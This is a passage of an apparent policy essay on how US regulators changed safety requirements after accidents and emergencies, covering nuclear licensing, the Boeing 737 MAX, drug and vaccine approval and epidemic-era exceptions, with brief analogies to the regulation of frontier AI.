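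The safety requirements lasted longer. The NRC still describes the changes after the accident as permanent. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, criticized the agency's enforcement, concluding after a two-year investigation that it had let serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

Congress moved to ease licensing in 2024, when the ADVANCE Act told the NRC to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, and on May 23 he ordered an overhaul of the NRC. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the agency to decide on any application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months. If the agency takes longer, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect from the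 applicant. The NRC must also reconsider its radiation limits and rewrite its regulations as a whole.

Electricity for AI was one of several reasons for the order, which names AI once, as an example of an energy-intensive industry that reactors could power. The order also cites dependence on geopolitical rivals and recent blackouts in Spain and Portugal, but not January's emergency declaration. AI is more prominent in a companion order on the nuclear industry, which refers to "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and sets a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. An expected power shortage and a race with other countries thus helped to loosen licensing requirements that the Three Mile Island accident had tightened. But Congress had already begun this change with the ADVANCE Act, and the emergency accelerated it.

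The order's main targets include radiation standards and an independent review committee, both of which predate the Three Mile Island accident. It doesn't single out operator training or evacuation plans, so it also isn't simply a reversal of the 1980 rules. However, Isaiah Taylor, who founded a reactor company, told reporters that existing safety regulations were "largely reactionary to Three Mile Island" (Michigan Public, 2025).

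### The case for faster licensing and the case against

The reformers' main argument is that the NRC counted the risks of reactors and ignored the downsides of not having them. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. These figures are based on when construction was approved, so the later one leaves out the 40-odd reactors that received operating licences in the 1980s. They also don't separate reactors that the NRC held up from those that nobody wanted to build. The order's point that other energy sources carry risks too, such as air pollution, is more convincing, since a reactor's safety file doesn't include deaths from coal smoke.

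Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object that the 18-month limit applies whether or not a design has a safety record. Current radiation limits assume that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The order calls this assumption unscientific. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international radiation bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the assumption, and that the order offers no tested alternative. They acknowledge that the risk from very low doses is hard to measure. This leaves room for honest disagreement about the limits but is a poor reason to call the existing ones baseless.

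They also doubt that faster licensing can solve the problem used to justify it. AI companies have asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and developing one often takes ten to twenty years. If so, skipping a safety review would help much less than the talk of an emergency implies, because most of the delay would remain. This objection is weaker for demand in the late 2030s, which reactors licensed now could help meet.

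Another dispute concerns the NRC's independence. A separate order in February 2025 had given the White House budget office oversight of the agency's rulemaking. Reactors in an Energy Department pilot programme don't need an NRC licence, and the department has promised their designs a fast track if their makers later seek a licence. Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025) questioned how quickly an understaffed commission could decide. The May order required the NRC to cut staff but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow.

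Rewriting the rules has itself taken time. The order required proposed rules by February 23, 2026, and final ones by that November (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). A 553-page licensing proposal came out around the start of July. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it perhaps the most consequential in a generation. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final only in October, 17 months after Trump signed the order. The new rule lets applicants use test data from Energy and War Department demonstration reactors, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

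Later that month the agency finalised a rule on the hearings in which opponents can contest a licence, which often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a target of about a year for most cases, which the NRC hopes to reach partly by starting hearings before its staff finish their technical review. The rule loosens licensing by shortening reviews, but applicants must still meet the same standards.

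A rule the NRC announced in November changes who checks an application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. It could give the experts more time for unfamiliar designs, where their advice is most useful. However, the Three Mile Island accident began with a stuck valve in a conventional reactor, and the NRC's staff had known about many of the weaknesses that made it worse but had not thought them important.

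## Aircraft certification after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash killed everyone on board in October 2018, and grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019. By contrast, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors after a single accident that released little radiation.

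### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for an airliner's design once the maker has shown that it meets the agency's safety standards. It then issues an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, which clears it for delivery. A maker that updates an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original.

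The FAA has too few staff to check everything itself, so federal law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's own employees. The agency has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, a unit of Boeing employees acts on the agency's behalf. The unit was supposed to handle familiar, low-risk designs so that the FAA could examine anything new or critical to safety.

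In practice Boeing's employees did much more. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the MAX. The report also cites a Boeing survey from that month in which 39% of the employees acting for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure." AI companies also do much of the testing of their own models, but mostly without a regulator that can take over the work.

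### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

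Competition also affected pilot training. Airlines save money when their pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training, and Boeing made avoiding that training a central goal of the MAX programme. But the larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

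In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the outcome as "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

The FAA paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an older system. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found that key FAA engineers did not know Boeing had later revised MCAS. The FAA initially reserved the right to review the software, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

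The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The formal requirements stayed the same while the FAA's own scrutiny shrank. Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing wanted a quick and cheap certification, but it doesn't fully explain why the FAA delegated so much. The agency had been relying more on manufacturers' employees for years as aircraft grew more complex.

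### The first crash and the emergency directive

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Because of a faulty sensor, MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had developed the same fault on a flight the day before. The crew of that flight survived because a third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to switch off the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. Their captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

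On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive. It warned that a bad sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, and it referred pilots to existing procedures, according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The directive mentioned neither MCAS nor the Lion Air crash. By then the FAA had decided that the permanent fix was to redesign the software, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft. Later that month a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software changes would take "maybe six weeks-ish."

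An FAA risk analysis finished on December 3 estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The analysis assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that only one pilot in a hundred would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. The House report gives the forecast period as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. An FAA spokesman replied that such analyses tend to overstate risk, according to a Wall Street Journal story reposted by ProgramBusiness as *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

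The forecast is less damning than it looks because it covers 30 years without a fix to MCAS, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the predicted crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, a fleet of 350 flying for seven months has roughly a 2% chance of a fatal crash. An official could have thought that tolerable, given the disruption of a grounding. But the result depends heavily on how often pilots are assumed to respond wrongly. If one in ten did, the chance would rise to about 20%. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption the FAA relied on, because its own test pilot had already failed in a simulator.

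Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387 and putting more people at risk. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019. A February draft of the review found that Boeing had complied with all the regulations and that nothing required corrective action.

### Why the second crash led to a grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The next day China grounded the MAX, and the FAA told other regulators that it had no data to justify any action. By March 12 Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore had grounded the aircraft too, but that evening the FAA repeated that it had found "no basis" for doing so.

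The FAA reversed its position within a day. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, the overlaid paths of the two flights, which looked alike. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, which is when MCAS can activate. Bahrami went to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA issued the order that afternoon.

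The number of deaths can't explain the difference, since the second crash killed fewer people than the first. After the first crash, officials could blame the pilots or the airline, Lion Air, which had a poor safety record and which the European Union had banned from 2007 to 2016. In February 2019 Bahrami and other FAA officials described the crash to DeFazio as a "one-off." The second crash made that explanation much less plausible because it involved a different airline with a better reputation and happened four months after the directive meant to prevent another crash. Repeated crashes of a new aircraft may change policy more than a single one, as repeated floods do.

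Pressure from other regulators probably mattered too. Each new grounding abroad made it harder for the FAA to defend its inaction, and fear of blame would have pushed it towards joining them. Bahrami attributed the decision to the new data alone. The two explanations are hard to separate because the data arrived just as the FAA was becoming isolated. But China and the European countries grounded the plane before Boeing presented its comparison, so a regulator could decide without that evidence that two similar crashes in five months justified a grounding.

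The FAA also faced a harder decision than the NRC, which only had to withhold licences from reactors that had not started up. The FAA had to ground aircraft that airlines were already using, and it wanted proof of danger first. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who became administrator later in 2019, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft after the first crash by saying the agency had thought its directive was sufficient. He also told Congress that the FAA hadn't known the root cause at the time, but in later written answers he acknowledged that it had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS. A regulator would face the same problem with an AI model that had already been released, and if the model was open, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

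### Twenty months on the ground

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, far longer than Boeing had predicted. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes how the agency worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels to identify seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes. Boeing then submitted new software that uses both flight computers at once, and the FAA repeatedly tested how it behaved when parts failed. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and so that it would not activate repeatedly. In January 2020 Boeing gave up its original goal of avoiding simulator training and recommended it for MAX pilots.

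Even this review had some of the same weaknesses as the first. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were meant to replace the assumption about pilots' reactions that had proved wrong in both crashes.

The delay was expensive. The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by September 2020. Southwest Airlines was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total. But passengers could travel on other aircraft, and from March 2020 the pandemic left airlines with far more seats than they could fill.

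After the second crash, most people blamed the aircraft. The FAA already had the power to ground it, and the public lost little by waiting for it to return to service. Airbus would keep competing in the meantime, but its gains hurt Boeing rather than the FAA. A software fix was already in development, and years of criticism of the FAA for delegating certification work to manufacturers had given Congress material for a new law.

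### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The Act kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a finding that a critical design feature of an airliner meets the standards. The FAA also approves each of the manufacturer's employees who acts on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command, a requirement that would have covered MCAS.

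The two parties disagreed about how much blame the FAA deserved. Republicans on the House committee called the Democratic staff's report "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. AJOT reported that earlier in 2020 their leaders had stressed that the FAA followed its process, but accepted that it had to re-examine the assumptions behind its decisions. That was enough common ground for a law, because both parties agreed that Boeing had followed the process, and the process had still approved an unsafe aircraft.

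The DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 further recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. The office still doubted that the FAA's oversight could detect the next serious problem in the work delegated to Boeing.

### How long the stricter rules lasted

Congress relaxed one part of the Act after two years. The Act had barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which sorts warnings by urgency so that pilots can see what to deal with first. Two versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, lacked such a system, and Boeing was not going to get them certified in time. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX aircraft had the same cockpit alerts. In December 2022 Congress waived the deadline for both versions and in return required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

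The FAA tightened its oversight again after a new accident. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, whereas in 2019 it had waited for a second crash before grounding the MAX. The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The cap gave the FAA a way to make Boeing fix its factories before it could sell more aircraft, though it did not add a test that each aircraft had to pass.

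The FAA has since returned some powers to Boeing. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for every new MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing them in alternate weeks, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). The FAA found that its inspectors and Boeing's employees were reaching similar results, and in July 2026 it gave the job back to Boeing for both models. By then it had also raised the production limit to 47 a month. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) called the change a significant milestone as Boeing increased production.

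Boeing clearly benefited commercially from this decision, but the FAA had evidence for it. The FAA compared Boeing's checks with its own for months, and the results matched, before it stopped doing its own. By contrast, Congress granted the 2022 waiver because a deadline had arrived. The FAA also kept its inspectors in the factories, and its administrator said they could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. Whether they find defects earlier will be a better test of the change than the months of matching results, because Boeing's employees knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own.

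The MAX 10 received its certificate on October 20, 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, although Congress had by then waived the alerting deadline. The approval set the deadline for improvements that Congress had demanded in exchange for the waiver. By October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash, existing MAX aircraft must have a system to deal with false sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Boeing was still waiting for an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

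## Drug approval after poisonings and withdrawals

In 1937 no federal law required companies to test a drug for safety before selling it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not keep a poisonous new medicine off the market. The NRC and the FAA, by contrast, could already stop reactors and aircraft when accidents happened in their industries. Frontier AI in 2026 is in a similar position to drugs in 1937. Three drug disasters over the seventy years after 1937 led Congress to create today's US drug approval system.

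### The 1937 poisonings

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid, and the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

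The FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug because it was misbranded. The name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

By then, a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the public outcry pushed the bill through and reshaped its drug provisions. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin later examined how much of the law resulted from the poisonings.

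The new section on drugs required a company to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the agency went from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs to increasingly evaluating new ones. The voluntary AI framework of June 2026 has a similar waiting period but gives the government no legal power to object.

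### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

The 1938 rule kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, off the US market. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety, and each time the company had to resubmit, which restarted the 60-day review period. The application was still pending when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects. But the rule barely regulated clinical trials. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 US patients had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial by 1962. The FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

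Senator Estes Kefauver had already written a drug bill after holding hearings on high drug prices and doubtful claims about drugs' effectiveness. The bill was struggling in Congress until newspapers reported how narrowly the country had escaped a thalidomide disaster. Kefauver then revived it with provisions the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses passed it unanimously on October 2, 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

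Under the 1962 amendments, a new drug could no longer go on sale simply because the FDA had done nothing to stop it. The company needed the agency's approval, and the FDA had 180 days to evaluate each application. Companies also had to prove with well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked, get informed consent from the people in those studies, and report serious side effects after the drug went on sale.

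Requiring proof of effectiveness would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Congress adopted the requirement because it was already in Kefauver's bill. The bill's main proposal for lowering prices, which would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors, did not survive. An accident can therefore lead to an existing proposal becoming law even if the proposal would not have prevented the accident. Yudkowsky and Soares want to be ready for this kind of opportunity.

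### Vioxx and drugs already on sale

The third disaster involved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that had passed all the tests and won FDA approval in 1999. A large trial published the following year found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug might have protected the heart. The FDA couldn't order a new warning on its own, so it negotiated with Merck over the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

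No bill was close to passing when Merck withdrew the drug. Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate drug safety centre within the FDA in 2005, and Senators Michael Enzi and Edward Kennedy introduced a different bill in 2006. Congress acted in September 2007 because it had to renew an expiring law under which drug companies pay fees to fund the FDA's reviews. It added new safety powers to the renewal but left out the separate centre. This came three years after the withdrawal, whereas in 1962 President Kennedy signed that year's drug law less than three months after the first big American newspaper story on thalidomide.

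The 2007 Act let the FDA require new studies of a drug already on sale and order changes to its safety warnings. The agency could also impose conditions on how doctors and pharmacists supply a risky drug, including when it first approved the drug. Apart from that last power, the Act mostly tightened control after release and left the tests before release alone. That suited the problem, because the extra heart attacks from Vioxx were hard to spot in pre-approval trials of the usual size and length. Some dangers of an AI model may likewise appear only once millions of people are using it.

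### The Cutter incident

In the spring of 1955 the US government rushed out a polio vaccine and stopped using it less than four weeks later. Polio paralysed thousands of Americans a year, mostly children and mostly in summer. The vaccine, developed by Jonas Salk, consisted of poliovirus that manufacturers had inactivated with formaldehyde. If some of the virus survived, the vaccine could cause polio.

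Officials knew about this danger. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) shows that two of the first six lots its laboratory tested for the 1954 field trial failed, and two others failed the manufacturer's own tests. The organisers postponed the trial for four weeks and required the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories all to test the vaccine before any child in the trial received it.

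The vaccine for general use got less scrutiny. On April 12, 1955, the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that the field trial had succeeded. A group of consultants unanimously recommended licensing, and the Secretary of Health, Oveta Culp Hobby, licensed six manufacturers the same day. Officials could move that fast because they had been collecting the companies' records and samples since January. They released 13 lots on April 12 and 13, four of them from Cutter Laboratories in California. They released most lots based on the manufacturers' records. The government's laboratory had finished its more sensitive test for live virus on only about half of them.

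Those records were seriously incomplete because a manufacturer had to report only on the lots it wanted to sell. Officials couldn't see how many others it had thrown away. When the Public Health Service later examined the full records, it found that live virus had fairly often survived past the point where the process should have destroyed it. A regulator that received test results only for the version of an AI model its maker wanted to release would similarly miss any failures in the versions the maker had discarded.

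On April 25 officials learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Reports of five more cases, all in California, arrived the next day. On April 27 the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors within an hour. Expert advisers recommended continuing with the other manufacturers' vaccine, but a smaller group then heard how often those manufacturers' lots had also failed. On May 7 Scheele recommended that doctors stop all polio vaccinations until government scientists had inspected the plants.

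*Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, reports 204 cases of polio linked to Cutter's vaccine, including 158 paralytic cases and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine, and the others had caught the virus from vaccinated children, mostly within the family. Later counts differ, and CDC's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives 260 cases.

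By May officials faced blame for hurrying. Democrats in Congress attacked Hobby, and one demanded that Congress "straighten out this mess", according to Press' *Vaccine Used “Too Soon”* (1955). According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, President Eisenhower told reporters on May 11 that there had been "great pressure" to bring the vaccine out and that scientists had probably "tried to shortcut a little bit", but he stressed that he was speculating. Three weeks later, in his *Statement by the President on the Polio Vaccine Situation* (1955), he defended the delay, saying it had given scientists time to design more sensitive tests.

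By May 27, all six manufacturers had accepted the new requirements, which made them test for live virus at two critical points, one of them after bottling. Some companies had feared that the government would go to "unrealistic" extremes, according to *U.S. Tightens Standard Of Polio Vaccine*, a press report from that week. A committee that included Salk and Francis began advising on each batch before release. The Public Health Service decided to replace its minimum requirements, which were formally only guidance, with binding regulations. In June it replaced its small vaccine laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards. By that November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards.

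An accident crisis had thus broken out during an outside emergency. Polio was as dangerous in May as it had been in April, and the summer peak was closer, but the estimated chance that the vaccine was dangerous had risen. The government kept the halt short by inspecting one company at a time, and cleared the first vaccine for use again on May 13, less than a week after Scheele's recommendation. Supplies took much longer to recover. The government had released about 9 million doses before it tightened the requirements, but only 1.8 million in the six weeks afterwards. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported that by late summer 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, out of a planned 20 million.

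In all four drug cases, people blamed the product, and no rival stood to gain much from an American delay. The harm from waiting was obvious only in the polio case. Officials could already keep thalidomide and the polio vaccine off the market, but they couldn't do so with the elixir, and they had few options with Vioxx short of banning it. Congress had a bill well advanced only in the elixir case in 1937 and the thalidomide case in 1962.

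### What the stricter rules cost

The delay in 1955 may have paralysed more children than Cutter's vaccine did. Langmuir and colleagues reported that about 4 in every 100,000 vaccinated children aged six to ten in upstate New York developed paralytic polio between May and October, compared with 21 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children. If the same difference applied to the 13.5 million children who missed the planned vaccinations, the vaccine would have prevented about 2,300 cases of paralytic polio among them.

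That figure probably overstates the harm done by the suspension. Many of the children would have received the vaccine only partway through the polio season, and the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups may have differed in other ways. Two manufacturers were also having trouble making consistent vaccine, so going ahead without waiting would not have provided 20 million safe doses. More faulty lots could have turned parents against vaccination altogether. Neal Nathanson, who helped investigate the outbreak, recalled in the CDC account that people began to doubt every other vaccine.

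Even so, investigators could often recognise a child harmed by Cutter's vaccine, but not one who caught polio because the vaccine came late. In about two-thirds of the vaccinated patients who became paralysed, paralysis began in the injected limb, while children harmed by the delay looked like any other polio patients.

The best-known attempt to measure such hidden losses is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper on the 1962 amendments. He calculated that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. A statistical model based on the earlier years predicted that the higher rate would have continued, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also found little sign that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug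 spending.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that a model fitted to the boom years of the 1950s would predict a continued boom. Research was also becoming less productive in countries that had not passed such a law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from this wider decline by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the amendments, the law accounts for a substantial part of the American fall but not all of it.

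A simple count of lost drugs also treats each one as a loss to patients, but many of the older drugs did not work. The 1962 law also covered drugs already on sale, and the Neal Museum describes how government contractors reviewed those approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that the effectiveness requirement achieved little, since patients had been paying for those products and sometimes taking them instead of something better. The amendments probably delayed or prevented some useful drugs, but nobody has a reliable count of the people who would have benefited from those drugs.

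Almost all the political pressure on the FDA used to be for more caution in approving drugs. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. That changed when AIDS patients, and later the daily death counts of Covid-19, drew as much attention to people waiting for treatments as to people harmed by bad ones.

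## Epidemics that loosened medical approval

The strongest evidence that governments drop testing requirements in an emergency comes from epidemics. In several, US officials let people use drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests with less evidence than the law normally required, or took away the usual right to sue the manufacturer. They reversed some of these decisions within weeks, but others became permanent.

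### AIDS and faster approval

In the mid-1980s, AIDS killed most patients within about two years, and no approved drug worked against the virus. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's research on infectious diseases, recalls in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that the FDA took several years to approve a treatment. He thought this approach worked well for other diseases but was "ill-suited" to HIV.

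The FDA approved AZT, the first drug that helped people with AIDS, in March 1987, less than four months after its maker applied. In the drug's main trial, people with AIDS took either AZT or a placebo for 24 weeks. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, one of the 145 people on AZT died, compared with 19 of the 137 on placebo.

The trial was too short to reveal that the virus soon became resistant to AZT taken alone, after which most patients fell ill again. The drug also caused severe anaemia and liver problems, as *Past HIV-1 Medications and the Current Status of Combined Antiretroviral Therapy Options* notes. But one in seven people on placebo had died within six months, so keeping them on it for longer would have led to more deaths. The FDA accepted a shorter test of AZT than usual, but still required a trial that could show whether the drug kept patients alive.

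Activists wanted the FDA to make such exceptions routine. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes three changes that followed. In 1987 the FDA formalised how patients could get experimental drugs outside a trial. In 1988 it created an expedited route through which it could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases without the large final trials it usually required. In 1990 a "parallel track" let patients who couldn't join a trial of an experimental AIDS drug get the drug while the trial continued.

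*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the protest group ACT UP with shortening drug approval by at least two years. The group's best-known protest, outside FDA headquarters in October 1988, came only ten days before the agency published the expedited route, so it can't have been the main cause. The Reagan administration already wanted lighter regulation, and a task force under Vice President George Bush had asked the FDA for faster procedures.

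In 1992 the FDA went further with a rule on accelerated approval. A company could win approval by showing that a drug improved a substitute measure, such as the number of immune cells in a patient's blood, if that measure was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to confirm the benefit in further trials, so part of the testing moved to after release. In 1995 the FDA used the rule to approve saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs that, combined with others, eventually gave many people with HIV a near-normal life expectancy.

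Both routes outlasted the emergency, and cancer drugs now account for most accelerated approvals. Patients with other fatal diseases wanted the same speed, and companies had an interest in keeping it. Confirming a drug's benefit after approval has proved harder than expected. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. In 2022 Congress tightened the 1992 rule by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

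### The 1976 swine flu programme

A government can also speed up a release by changing who pays if the product causes harm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain that officials feared was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Manufacturers tested the vaccine on volunteers, but their insurers refused to cover claims from so many people, and the companies would not supply the vaccine without insurance.

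In August Congress removed this obstacle by making the federal government liable, so anyone harmed by the vaccine had to claim against the government instead of the manufacturer. A false alarm helped the bill pass, when a deadly pneumonia among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia looked for a few days as if it might be swine flu. The law didn't change any testing requirements, but it removed a financial reason for the manufacturers to be careful.

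Vaccinations began in October. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the flu had not spread. But doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess in 1976 at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which would mean some 400 cases among 40 million people. The government suspended the programme on December 16.

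*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* argues that the benefits would have outweighed this risk if the flu had been spreading. That is plausible, since even the fairly mild flu pandemic of 2009 killed about 40 Americans per million. In the inequality for keeping a test, the harm from waiting had fallen to almost nothing by December 1976, so a small danger was enough to justify a halt. During the polio epidemics of 1955, by contrast, officials resumed vaccination within a week of suspending it over the Cutter incident.

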